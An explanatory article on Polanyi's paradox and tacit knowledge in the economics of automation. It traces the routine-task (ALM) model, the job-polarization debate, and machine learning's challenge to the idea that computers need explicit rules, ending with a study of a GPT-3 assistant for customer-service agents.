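# Polanyi's paradox in the economics of automation and machine learning

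## Tacit knowledge and the idea of routine work, 1966 to 2003

Polanyi's paradox is a limit on automation. People do many things well without being able to state the rules they follow, and a programmer who does not know the rules of a task cannot write them into a program. The economist David Autor named the paradox in 2014 after Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) gives examples ranging from breaking an egg over the edge of a mixing bowl to developing a hypothesis.

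Economists care about Polanyi's paradox because it affects who gains and who loses from computers. When people can state the rules for a task, a machine can take it over, and the wage for that work tends to fall towards the cost of the machine. Workers whose tasks can't be reduced to rules keep their work, and often become more valuable as the work around them gets cheaper. This distinction described the effect of computers on jobs fairly well for several decades. Machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples without being told the rules, has since put in question whether computers are limited to tasks whose rules people can state.

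Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in doing something but cannot fully put into words. Its opposite is codified or explicit knowledge, which someone has written down as facts, rules or procedures.

### What Polanyi meant by tacit knowing

Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by observing that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Later in the book, he wrote that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace a driver's skill. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966), a journal article, describes a hypothetical learner who has never seen a car and memorises a driving manual. The learner must then match the illustrations to the parts of a real car, sit at the wheel and try out the operations. By the time the learner can drive, the text has moved to the back of the mind and the skill has almost entirely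 replaced it.

Polanyi explained these examples with a theory of attention. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face as a whole and relies on the nose, the brow and the set of the mouth without focusing on them. Polanyi called awareness of the whole focal and awareness of the particulars subsidiary, and said that we attend *from* the particulars *to* the whole. Similarly, a person learning to feel the way in the dark with a stick at first notices it jerking against the palm. With practice, the person stops attending to the jerks and feels the far end of the stick touching things.

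Polanyi argued that knowing the rules of a skill does not by itself enable someone to perform it, so tacit knowledge is more than rules a skilled person has forgotten. He gave the rule for staying upright on a bicycle: when the bicycle leans by an angle α at speed v, steer into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius proportional to v²/α. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this. "Such knowledge is ineffectual, unless known tacitly," Polanyi wrote. Attention to the parts can even destroy the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on the fingers and seizes up. Four years earlier, in *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) had granted that motion studies (close observation of a worker's movements) can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that this helps in training. But the learner still has to discover how to coordinate them. Polanyi also did not equate tacit with unconscious.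 A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body, yet could not state the principles that maintain the balance.

Polanyi also had some experimental support. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when questioned. They had learned the association without ever being able to state it, so they had not forgotten a rule they once knew.

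Polanyi went on to conclude that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since even a written instruction is useless until somebody understands it. The economists who later borrowed from him needed only the weaker claim that people cannot state the procedure they follow. They tended to treat tacit knowledge as a set of existing rules that nobody has spelled out, and Polanyi's writing partly supports this view. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes a passage from his earlier book *Personal Knowledge* in which an apprentice picks up the rules of an art, "including those which are not explicitly known to the master himself". The difference between the two readings matters for automation because somebody may one day work out an unstated rule, but on Polanyi's fuller account the rule would still be only part of the skill.

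### What computers do

By the end of the 1990s, economists had solid evidence that industries, firms and plants that adopted computers also employed more college-educated workers, but they had no good explanation for the correlation. The standard term for it was skill-biased technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) complained that this term labels the correlation without explaining it. They wanted to know what computers do, or what people do with them, that increases demand for educated workers.

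Their answer starts by treating a job as a bundle of tasks, each a unit of work that produces output. A task is routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in this sense, and so is much of bookkeeping. Autor later stressed that tasks are routine because someone can codify them completely, not because they are boring. Cleaning an office, for example, is not routine, even though it may be tedious.

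Autor and colleagues based the other category, non-routine tasks, on Polanyi. They quoted his lines about knowing more than we can tell and about the driver, and defined non-routine tasks as those "fitting Polanyi's description", where people do not understand the rules well enough to put them into code. Their two main examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque.

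Non-routine tasks come in two broad kinds, abstract and manual. Abstract tasks call for problem-solving, creativity or persuasion and are typical of professional and managerial jobs. The 2003 paper lists medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others. Manual tasks call for physical adaptability or for dealing with people in person, and are typical of service jobs such as cleaning. These labels come from Autor's 2014 paper. The 2003 paper calls the first kind "nonroutine analytic" and "interactive" tasks, and uses "manual" for physical work of any sort, including routine assembly.

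They used these categories to argue that computers replace workers in routine tasks and complement them in non-routine ones, a claim now called the ALM hypothesis after their initials. One input complements another if its value rises when the other becomes cheaper or better; a substitute's value falls. A lawyer with quick access to every relevant case does better legal research, so quick searching raises the value of the lawyer's judgement. It lowers the value of a filing clerk's work. Earlier office machinery had the opposite effect, greatly increasing the demand for clerks.

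Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, pointed out that economists have used the hypothesis in two forms, sometimes within one paper. In the weak form, machines are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones. In the strong form, machines can do routine tasks but cannot do non-routine ones. The 2003 paper uses both. Its text describes the need for explicit instructions as a binding constraint "at present", and a footnote mentions that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Another footnote points out that a machine need not copy everything a worker does, since cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation. In the paper's algebra, however, computers do only routine work.

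### The model

The economy in the model produces a single output, Q, which sells at a price of one:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of non-routine work in production. R and C are added together, so computer capital is a perfect substitute for routine labour. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so each unit of it produces more when there is more routine input. Anyone can buy computer capital at a price ρ, which keeps falling for reasons outside the model.

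No employer will pay a worker more for a unit of routine work than it costs to have a computer do it, so the routine wage equals ρ. The ratio of routine to non-routine input is θ = (R + C)/N. Firms buy routine input until its marginal product, (1−β)θ^(−β), falls to ρ. The non-routine wage is then βθ^(1−β), which rises with θ.

Suppose that β = 0.5 and the price of computing falls from 0.5 to 0.25. At the old price, 0.5 × θ^(−0.5) = 0.5, so θ = 1. At the new price, 0.5 × θ^(−0.5) = 0.25, so θ = 4. The routine wage falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the non-routine wage, 0.5 × θ^0.5, rises from 0.5 to 1.

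Before the price fell, a worker who could supply either 3 units of routine work or 1 unit of non-routine work earned 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from routine work and would have earned 0.5 from non-routine work. Afterwards routine work pays this worker 0.75 and non-routine work pays 1, so the worker switches and earns 1 instead of 1.5. Someone who was already doing 1 unit of non-routine work sees earnings double. Someone who could supply 5 units of routine work or 1 of non-routine work stays in routine work, and their earnings drop from 2.5 to 1.25. The model therefore leaves many workers worse off, including some who switch to the work that now pays them more. The model also implies that the economy uses more routine input relative to non-routine input than before, even as people leave routine work, because computers more than replace the routine work those people did.

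The authors left non-routine manual work, such as truck driving and cleaning, out of the model because, in their view, computers neither replaced it nor helped it much. This work later became important in research on job polarization, the growth of high-wage and low-wage jobs at the expense of middle-wage ones.

### The evidence from 1960 to 1998

To test this, Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did at work as well as what schooling they had. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a handbook for which US Department of Labor examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The team picked five ratings to represent five kinds of task and joined them to census and survey data on who held which job. Because the ratings have no natural scale, the team converted them into centiles of the 1960 distribution, which puts the average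 for every kind of task at 50 in 1960.

| Kind of task | Rating used | 1970 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics required | 51.9 | 58.7 | +6.8 |
| Non-routine interactive | Direction, control and planning | 50.7 | 62.2 | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | 53.1 | 44.4 | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | 53.5 | 49.2 | −4.3 |
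| Non-routine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | 46.2 | 41.3 | −4.9 |

Both the timing and the differences between industries fit the hypothesis. Routine cognitive and routine manual work were both growing in the 1960s, before computers spread. Routine cognitive work began to decline in the 1970s and routine manual work in the 1980s. Industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers. A routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 predicted that the proportion of workers using a computer in 1997 would be about 13 points higher. Between 1970 and 1998, the industries that computerised fastest generally moved furthest from routine to abstract tasks, but the authors found no significant link of this kind for the 1960s.

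The same shift appeared among workers with only a high school education, so it was not simply a result of these industries hiring graduates, who do more abstract work wherever they go. It also appeared within occupations whose names had not changed. In 1976 the government's careers handbook described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers; by 2000 it listed training new staff and doing research on the internet among their duties. Between the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary*, routine cognitive work declined most in the occupations that had computerised most. No such pattern appeared for routine manual work.

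The ratings are the weak point, because none of them measures whether anyone can state the rules of a job, which is what "routine" is supposed to mean. Finger dexterity is the measure of routine manual work, and the Labor Department's own examples of it include packing eggs and fruit, which requires nimble fingers whether or not anyone could write a program to do it. When the authors tried broader composite measures, most of the pattern held. However, the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s, and the composite for interactive tasks showed a significant link in the 1960s, when there should have been none.

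To measure how much of the rising demand for graduates came from computers' effect on tasks, the paper first estimated how the share of college-educated workers in an industry or occupation varies with its mix of tasks. It then estimated how far computers had changed that mix, and compared the implied rise in demand for graduates with the total rise, which was about 3.9 log points a year from 1970 to 1998 (a log point is one hundredth of a natural-log difference, close to one per cent for small changes).

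Estimates of how much computers contributed to the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers depend heavily on the period and on what one counts. Computers account for 20 to 25 per cent of the rise from 1970 to 1998 if only the movement of workers between occupations is counted. They account for 60 to 90 per cent from 1980 to 1998 if changes inside occupations are added, and almost two-fifths of the computers' contribution comes from those changes. The published paper's abstract gives 60 per cent for the whole span from 1970, but the detailed calculations show a share that high only for years after 1980. The working-paper version of *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2001) had put it at 30 to 40 per cent for the same span. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. Autor, Levy and Murnane called the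 calculation "primarily illustrative" because it treats the spread of computers as an outside cause, whereas they thought that firms chose their computers and their mix of tasks together.

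## Autor's 2014 paper on jobs, wages and machines that learn

In February 2014 the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of leading academic economists about automation. Some 88 per cent agreed that it had not historically reduced employment in the United States. But 43 per cent agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated over the previous decade, while 28 per cent disagreed. Autor, who sat on the panel, called the result "stunning". That August he presented his paper on Polanyi's paradox at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that journalists and experts exaggerated how much machines replace workers and overlooked how much they make workers more valuable.

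Autor's examples of the paradox include breaking an egg, identifying a bird's species from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. People with very different amounts of schooling do these things, so the paradox could protect a cook and a scientist from automation while leaving a bookkeeper exposed.

Computer scientists already called a similar idea Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers can match adults at intelligence tests or draughts much more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Autor preferred Polanyi's name because Polanyi's observation also explains the pattern. People invented arithmetic and logic to deal with formal problems, so the rules were explicit from the start. Walking and common sense evolved, so programmers must first reverse-engineer abilities that people use without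 understanding how they work. Tacit knowledge also covers the judgement of a lawyer or a manager, which Moravec's contrast between reasoning and movement leaves out.

### Why automation can raise the value of the work that remains

Computers generally make the tasks they cannot take over more valuable, a point Autor called "as fundamental as it is overlooked". This result follows from the algebra of the ALM model. In 2014 he explained it with construction workers. Cranes, excavators and pneumatic nail guns have replaced so much labour that a given building needs far fewer workers than it did fifty years earlier, but the machinery produces nothing without workers to control and guide it. The driver of a front-end loader can do far more good or harm in a day than someone with a shovel, so the driver's judgement is worth more.

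The extreme case is the O-ring production function, proposed by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, in which a product fails if any step in making it fails. Suppose there are five steps, and four of them each work half the time. All four succeed only about 6 per cent of the time, so raising the reliability of the fifth from 80 to 90 per cent lifts the overall success rate from 5.0 to 5.6 per cent. If machines then make the other four steps 99 per cent reliable, the same improvement in the fifth lifts overall success from 77 to 86 per cent. This gives the employer a strong reason to pay for a careful worker at the fifth step, where there was little reason before.

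Even so, workers do not always gain. Autor set out three conditions that decide the matter:

- **Which tasks the worker supplies.** A labourer who can use a shovel but not an excavator will generally see wages fall as excavators spread.
- **How demand responds.** If builders' productivity outran the public's appetite for buildings, the value of extra construction could fall faster than output rose. Farming arguably went this way, since households now spend a smaller share of their income on food.
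- **How easily other people can enter the work.** In one extreme case, so many people became estate agents when house prices rose that the newcomers wiped out the average gain in earnings.

Professionals do well on all three. Easy access to information leaves them more time to interpret it. Demand has kept up with what they produce. Spending on medicine, for example, has risen as a share of the economy as doctors have become able to treat more conditions. Competitors arrive slowly because a new doctor or lawyer needs five to ten years of higher education.

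Service workers are in a much weaker position. Satellite navigation saves a truck driver some mileage and software helps a home health aide bill hours, but neither changes the core of the job. People buy more of these services as they grow richer, so computers can raise demand indirectly by raising incomes. But the jobs need little training, so anyone who loses a clerical or factory job can compete for them. Autor therefore expected service jobs to multiply without lasting wage gains, "except in tight labor markets", where employers are short of workers.

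### The shrinking middle

Autor divided American non-farm jobs into ten occupational groups. Four were middle-skill: sales; office and administrative work; production, craft and repair; and machine operators and labourers. Together these made up 60 per cent of employment in 1979, 49 per cent in 2007 and 46 per cent in 2012. Managerial, professional and technical jobs grew strongly over most of the period. Employment in each of the three low-skill service groups (protective services, food and cleaning, and personal care) grew by more than 10 per cent in the 1990s and again between 1999 and 2007.

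Autor reported much the same pattern in Europe, using figures from Goos, Manning and Salomons for 16 countries between 1993 and 2010. Middle-wage jobs lost share in every country, by amounts ranging from 4.9 percentage points in Portugal to 14.9 in Ireland. High-wage jobs gained share in every country, and low-wage jobs did so in 14 of the 16. This consistency makes a shared cause likely, though the large differences between countries suggest it was not the only one.

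Wages followed the pattern only at first. In the 1990s, pay in American service jobs grew faster than pay in middle-skill jobs. Between 2000 and 2007, service employment grew faster than any other category, yet service pay generally fell. Autor had a "strong hunch" that this change happened because the jobs were easy to enter. Several studies had found that people who would once have taken routine jobs, including young people starting work, were taking manual jobs instead. In a weak economy, they competed with less-educated workers and held wages down.

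### The dispute over polarization

Not everyone accepted that American jobs had polarized, or that polarization would explain wages. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), in *Don't Blame the Robots*, found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since at least 1950, both in decades when inequality fell and in decades when it rose. They found little growth in low-wage occupations, which employed 21.1 per cent of workers in 1979, 19.7 per cent in 1999 and 20.0 per cent in 2007. Pay did not follow employment either. Service workers received nearly all their wage growth in the late 1990s, when their share of jobs was flat. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Job polarization in the 2000s?*, Schmitt made a similar point about the whole workforce. Between 2000 and 2007 low-wage occupations expanded and high-wage ones did not, yet real wages rose by 2.6 per cent at the 10th percentile and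 7.6 per cent at the 90th.

Autor acknowledged that revisions to the official occupation codes make fully consistent counts over several decades essentially impossible, but he thought his critics' adjustments had produced anomalous results. He thought it beyond doubt that workers without degrees had moved from factory and clerical jobs into service jobs. He conceded more on wages, writing that employment polarization need not produce wage polarization and that readers could judge for themselves whether shifts between occupations help to explain inequality.

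In the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, Mishel objected that two of Autor's three conditions cannot explain why employment and wages diverged. If computers complement an occupation, or customers want more of what it produces, he argued, employment in that occupation should already reflect it. He doubted that the third condition, the supply of workers, could explain why pay in low-wage occupations kept level with pay in middle-wage ones in the 1980s, outpaced it in the 1990s and fell behind in the 2000s. Autor's partial answer was that employers were very short of workers in the 1990s and had plenty to choose from in the 2000s.

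Later work strengthened the critics' case on timing. In *Job Polarization in the U.S* (2011), Lefter and Sand had already found that the apparent difference between the 1980s and the 1990s disappeared once they made the occupation codes consistent. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* (2019), Hunt and Nunn used annual data and found that the share of workers in low-wage occupations rose only between 2002 and 2012. They traced the earlier growth to a change of codes in 2000. Since computers were in use and inequality was rising long before 2002, they concluded that computerisation could not be the common cause of inequality and polarization. They also calculated that 86 per cent of the rise in wage inequality from 1973 to 2018 occurred within detailed occupations.

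However, Hunt and Nunn confirmed that a growing proportion of workers without a college education worked in low-wage occupations, which matters for Polanyi's paradox. The trend did not appear in the workforce as a whole because these workers were a shrinking share of it. The decline of middle-wage jobs and the move of less-educated people into manual work are therefore better supported than a U-shaped pattern for the entire workforce. Both of these trends are only weakly linked to wage inequality, although comparisons between occupations miss any change in the tasks people do within them.

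### Professional work after 2000

The paper's own data posed another difficulty for the claim that computers complement abstract work. If they do, professional and managerial jobs should have kept growing as computers got cheaper, but the best-paid fifth of occupations gained no share of employment between 1999 and 2007. Autor wrote that the U-shaped pattern "came increasingly to resemble a downward ramp". Among college graduates, the proportion in abstract jobs fell by more than a percentage point between 1999 and 2012, while the proportion in manual jobs rose by 1.5 points.

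One possible explanation was that computers had begun to replace professionals. Autor thought this unlikely because firms would then have been buying more computers. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was almost 5 per cent of GDP in 2000, fell by a percentage point within two years, and stood at 3.5 per cent in early 2014. Beaudry, Green and Sand had proposed that a new technology needs many problem-solvers while firms are installing it and fewer once it is running. Robert Gordon had argued that the computer revolution had slowed. Autor doubted both accounts because each implies that investment would level off, but it had surged in the late 1990s and then collapsed. He instead blamed the bursting of the dot-com bubble, followed by the financial crisis and competition from Chinese imports, and admitted that he had no strong evidence for this.

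Later data fit a temporary slump reasonably well. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) found that investment in software and information processing had recovered to more than 4 per cent of GDP. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which had lost share between 2000 and 2012, grew from 6.5 per cent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 per cent in 2024. These increases count against Gordon's view but are less of a problem for Beaudry, Green and Sand, because a new round of technology would also create new demand for people to install it.

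### The forecast that polarization would end

Autor predicted that employment polarization "will not continue indefinitely", because many middle-skill jobs combine routine and non-routine tasks that employers cannot separate without a large drop in quality. He gave the example of a software helpline where a database stores the known problems and staff who know only what is on their screens politely read the answers aloud. This arrangement frustrates customers, and a technician who understands the software and can also talk to people is worth more. Autor expected jobs that combine both kinds of task to last, such as those of medical technicians, plumbers and electricians.

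Polarization did end, but not for the reason Autor expected. Deming and colleagues found that it slowed between 2010 and 2016 and then stopped. From 2016 to 2022, the employment shares of low-skill and middle-skill jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the high-skill share rose by slightly more than 4. Middle-skill jobs kept shrinking, but low-paid service jobs stopped growing, which Deming and colleagues attributed mainly to a shortage of workers and rising wages at the bottom. Autor was right that demand for highly skilled labour would keep rising. His mixed jobs may well have survived within the smaller middle, but they did not stabilise it.

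His exception for tight labour markets has held up better. Roh and Wilmers (2026), in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures*, used a large government survey of American workplaces to study pay and employment. Inequality began to fall around 2015, and by 2024 the fall had reversed about 40 per cent of the increase since 1982. Most of the decline in their data came from rising pay in low-wage occupations, and pay gaps between occupations narrowed where unemployment fell. These findings support Autor's argument that the supply of workers determines whether service workers gain. Clerical and production jobs continued to lose share, but changes in the mix of occupations contributed very little to the fall in inequality, which supports Mishel's view that job shifts are a poor guide to wages.

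### Two ways round the paradox

In the last part of the paper, Autor identified two ways engineers automate tasks whose rules nobody knows. The older one, which he called environmental control, changes the surroundings until the task becomes routine, but leaves the paradox in place. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position. Repair firms employ people to replace broken windscreens, because removing the old glass and preparing the frame require constant adjustment. Cars also depend on environmental control, since they need smooth paved surfaces, which hardly exist in nature.

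Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, did the same for warehouses. In an ordinary warehouse, workers called pickers run and climb among the shelves to find goods of every shape, which takes eyesight and dexterity that no robot of the time could match. Kiva rearranged the work so that its robots never had to touch the goods. The robots were motorised carts that slid under a rack of shelves, lifted it and drove it across a level floor. Software sent empty racks to people who stocked them and full racks to people who packed the orders, and a laser pointer showed the packers which item to take. The warehouse now needed much less tacit skill, and only for stocking and packing.

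Autor thought that Google's self-driving car belonged in the same category, though many people believed it had a driver's skill. The car compared what its sensors detected with maps on which engineers had marked every road, signal and obstacle by hand. It could brake or steer around pedestrians and other cars, but if the road differed from the map, for instance because a police officer was directing traffic, its human operator had to take over. Autor compared the car to a train on invisible tracks. On this account, engineers had automated city driving, one of the 2003 paper's two main examples of non-routine work, only on roads they had mapped in advance.

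The other approach is machine learning, which Autor described as an attempt "to make an end-run around" the paradox. His example was recognising a chair. A programmer might start with the rule that a chair has legs, arms, a seat and a back, but this excludes stools and armless chairs. Making the arms and back optional includes tables. More elaborate rules have the same problem, although any schoolchild can recognise a chair without being able to state the rule.

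Machine learning starts with a very large set of images in which people have labeled the objects. In a process called training, an algorithm works out statistically which features make an object more or less likely to be labeled "chair". The trained model then estimates whether objects in new images are chairs, including some whose shape or material differs from anything in the original set. The people who label the images use their tacit knowledge without having to explain it, so nobody has to write down what makes something a chair.

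Autor wrote that machine learning "potentially" gets round Polanyi's paradox. He found the products of the day, such as Google Translate and voice commands, accurate at times but usually "so-so". IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it answered a question about US cities with Toronto. Google had used 16,000 processors to find cats in YouTube videos, and one of the "cats" looked to Autor more like a pair of coffee cups. He regarded these systems as prototypes that were improving quickly, and reported that computer scientists disagreed about how much better they would get. Some expected more data and computing power to bring them up to human ability or beyond. Others suspected that the systems would be right on average but miss the rare exceptions that often matter most.

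Autor's deeper doubt was that images, however many there are, may not reveal what an object is for. A chair is made for a person to sit on. A traffic cone looks somewhat like a chair, but people rule it out by thinking about the human body and how uncomfortable the cone would be. Autor also wondered whether a machine that could reason this way about the purpose of chairs could do the same for bicycles, or would need a separate ability to judge whether a person could balance on one.

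In a footnote, Autor called it "a lovely irony" that a trained model cannot provide its programmers with the reasons for its decisions, so even when machine learning succeeds, nobody necessarily learns the rules.

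## What machines learned to do without being told the rules, 2015 to 2026

By 2017 machines were doing so many supposedly non-routine tasks that the economist Daniel Susskind thought something was wrong with the ALM hypothesis itself. The cases he collected included three tasks that Autor, Levy and Murnane had called non-routine in 2003: city driving, reading the handwriting on a cheque, and medical diagnosis. A basic driverless car appeared in 2005, and by 2017 software could read the handwriting and was making progress on diagnosis. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn listed waiting at table as hard to automate, and later that year two American restaurant chains announced that they would install 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015 Autor gave the example of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app for identifying birds came out before the end of the year.

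The cheque and bird cases are better evidence against the hypothesis than the restaurant tablet, because the task stayed the same and a machine learned to do it. The tablet has none of a waiter's skill. The restaurant has changed the job so that customers enter their own orders, which is closer to what Autor called environmental control.

### Whose rules does the machine follow?

Economists who wanted to keep the ALM hypothesis could reply that these tasks had been routine all along, because people follow rules without knowing it and machine learning uncovers them. Autor wrote in 2014 of machines "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply". Dana Remus and Frank Levy argued similarly that software that predicts court rulings turns a judge's unspoken procedure into an explicit formula based on features of the case, even though the judge may not experience the decisions as routine.

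Susskind thought this explanation incomplete because a machine may do a task by following rules that no person has ever followed, in which case it doesn't matter whether people can explain how they do it. He traced the older assumption that a machine must copy a specialist to the expert systems that researchers built until the 1980s, for which a specialist had to explain how to do a task before anyone could program it.

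His standard case was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating some 200 million positions a second. No human plays that way. But Deep Blue's programmers wrote its procedure down rather than having it learn from examples, so it followed explicit rules in the sense of the 2003 paper. Deep Blue therefore counts specifically against the assumption that explicit rules must come from the way people do the task.

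Susskind's medical example was a system that matched dermatologists at judging from a photograph whether a patch of skin was cancerous. Its developers trained a neural network on 129,450 images, and the network judges new pictures without looking anything up, though Susskind described it as searching those past cases for similar ones. Dermatologists had labelled the training images, so the network may have learned to use the same features they do, or it may have found other features that happen to go with the same labels. Its accuracy alone does not show which. Susskind acknowledged in a footnote that such systems are opaque, and took this as a reason to allow that they may follow rules unlike ours. It is equally a reason to doubt that anyone can confirm either explanation for a machine that learned from human judgements.

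AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2017, avoids this difficulty because its developers trained it without human games. They gave it the rules of Go and had it play against itself. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. A similar network that the developers trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard human sequences, but its strength did not depend on recovering what human players know but cannot say. Susskind was therefore right about Go. However, every game of Go has a definite winner and a computer can play millions of them cheaply, and few jobs offer either advantage.

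### Predicting what machines will learn

Susskind proposed replacing "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if someone can compose a routine that lets a machine perform it, whether or not people perform it that way. The ALM hypothesis becomes a special case, which holds when the machine has to follow human rules. Susskind kept the rest of its structure, with machines replacing workers in routinisable tasks and complementing them in the others. His conclusion was gloomier, because the set of routinisable tasks grows over time and leaves workers with fewer tasks that are safe from machines than economists had assumed.

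This is almost useless as a forecast, because we find out that a task is routinisable only when a machine does it. The 2003 definition at least gave people a way to predict which tasks machines could do, even if it was sometimes wrong. Susskind quoted a bolder rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate, either already or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Many such tasks are tacit, so Ng's rule implies that some tasks the ALM hypothesis treated as safe from automation would be among the first to be automated.

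Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, made an early attempt to work out in detail which tasks suit machine learning. Online crowdworkers rated 2,069 work activities against a rubric of 23 statements, marking each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One criterion was whether people can measure the actions and results well enough for a machine to learn how they are related. The researchers then matched the activities to 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations.

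Most occupations included some tasks suitable for machine learning, but few if any consisted entirely of them. Suitability scores varied much less between occupations (a standard deviation of 0.11) than between tasks (0.31), because nearly every job mixes suitable and unsuitable tasks. The paper concluded that employers would gain more from regrouping tasks into new jobs than from trying to automate whole jobs. Scores had almost no relation to pay, with a correlation of −0.14 between an occupation's score and its place in the wage ranking.

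The finding about mixed jobs is more believable than the ranking of occupations. Concierges and mechanical drafters ranked highest, followed by undertakers. Massage therapists ranked last and public address announcers fourth from last, which looks odd now that synthetic speech is common. The paper said that its rubric covered only what was technically feasible in the near term and would need updating.

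Later work suggests that the term "routinisable" needs more detail. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) compares several measures of AI exposure, meaning how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. For his own index, Schaal tried to avoid relying on current capabilities by scoring about 19,000 tasks on lasting features that the term leaves out, such as how much data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs and how widely people differ in their ability to do it. The index had no positive relationship with measures from before large language models. It agrees fairly well with a leading recent measure (a correlation of 0.72), but both use language models to rate the tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence that either will predict what machines go on to do.

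### Knowledge that belongs to a workplace

All these attempts divide jobs into tasks and judge each task separately. The MIT labour economist Michael Piore thought this method misses tacit knowledge almost entirely. His *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work* drew on years of watching factories install new equipment. He had expected each machine to arrive with a blueprint for running it, but the engineers who designed it, or the salespeople who sold it, worked with the plant's own maintenance workers to get it running and gradually handed it over to people with less formal training. Those workers came to understand the machine differently from the engineers, had great trouble putting their understanding into words, and often altered the equipment or the way they worked with each other.

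Piore concluded that tacit knowledge, like language, is social and depends on its setting. Workers create it as they work, so economists cannot treat it as a fixed stock of skill to match against a fixed list of tasks. He cited a Swedish ironworks at Horndal where productivity rose by about 2 per cent a year for 15 years without new investment. If he is right, asking which tasks a machine can do leaves out the relations between tasks, and the same technology will have different effects in different workplaces.

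This objection goes deeper than Susskind's. He questioned where economists had drawn the line between tasks, but not whether they should draw one. Piore's objection is also harder to test, because his evidence comes from close observation of particular workplaces and he offered no way to measure how much output depends on this kind of shared knowledge. He suspected that machine learning, which needs only a statistical fit with problems already solved, captures tacit knowledge more easily than formal knowledge. He therefore did not think that the social character of tacit knowledge protects it from machines.

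### An assistant trained on the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) tested whether a machine could pick up this kind of know-how in a customer-service department. They studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. The typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it working out what was wrong. The best agents asked more questions before offering a solution. They were also good at calming angry customers and explaining complicated things simply, skills that a manager would struggle to write down as rules.

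The assistant was built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its developers trained it further on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38 per cent of them.

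The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because only two people were available to train agents to use it. Members of the same team therefore got access at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not yet have it. Managers chose the order, and the agents they chose were already better than average. A simple comparison gives a rise of 24 per cent in problems solved per hour, but the rise was 15 per cent after the researchers adjusted for each agent's earlier performance and time in the job.

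Most of this gain went to novices. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36 per cent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Agents with over a year in the job solved no more problems per hour than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

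Three further results suggest that the assistant was spreading the best agents' habits:

- **Wording.** The chats of low-skilled and high-skilled agents became more alike. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and the low-skilled agents changed their wording more.
- **Outages.** When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely and was absent among those who had often ignored them.
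- **Rare problems.** The assistant shortened chats most, by 14 per cent, on moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom meets but which the training data still covered. The saving was about 10 per cent on the commonest problems.

The outage result is the most interesting of these because it means people learned something from the software that they could use without it. Nobody had to state the rules at any stage. The best agents showed their skill in their chats, the software picked up patterns from those chats, and novices copied its suggestions. But outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the evidence on wording is only suggestive because customers' questions also change over time.

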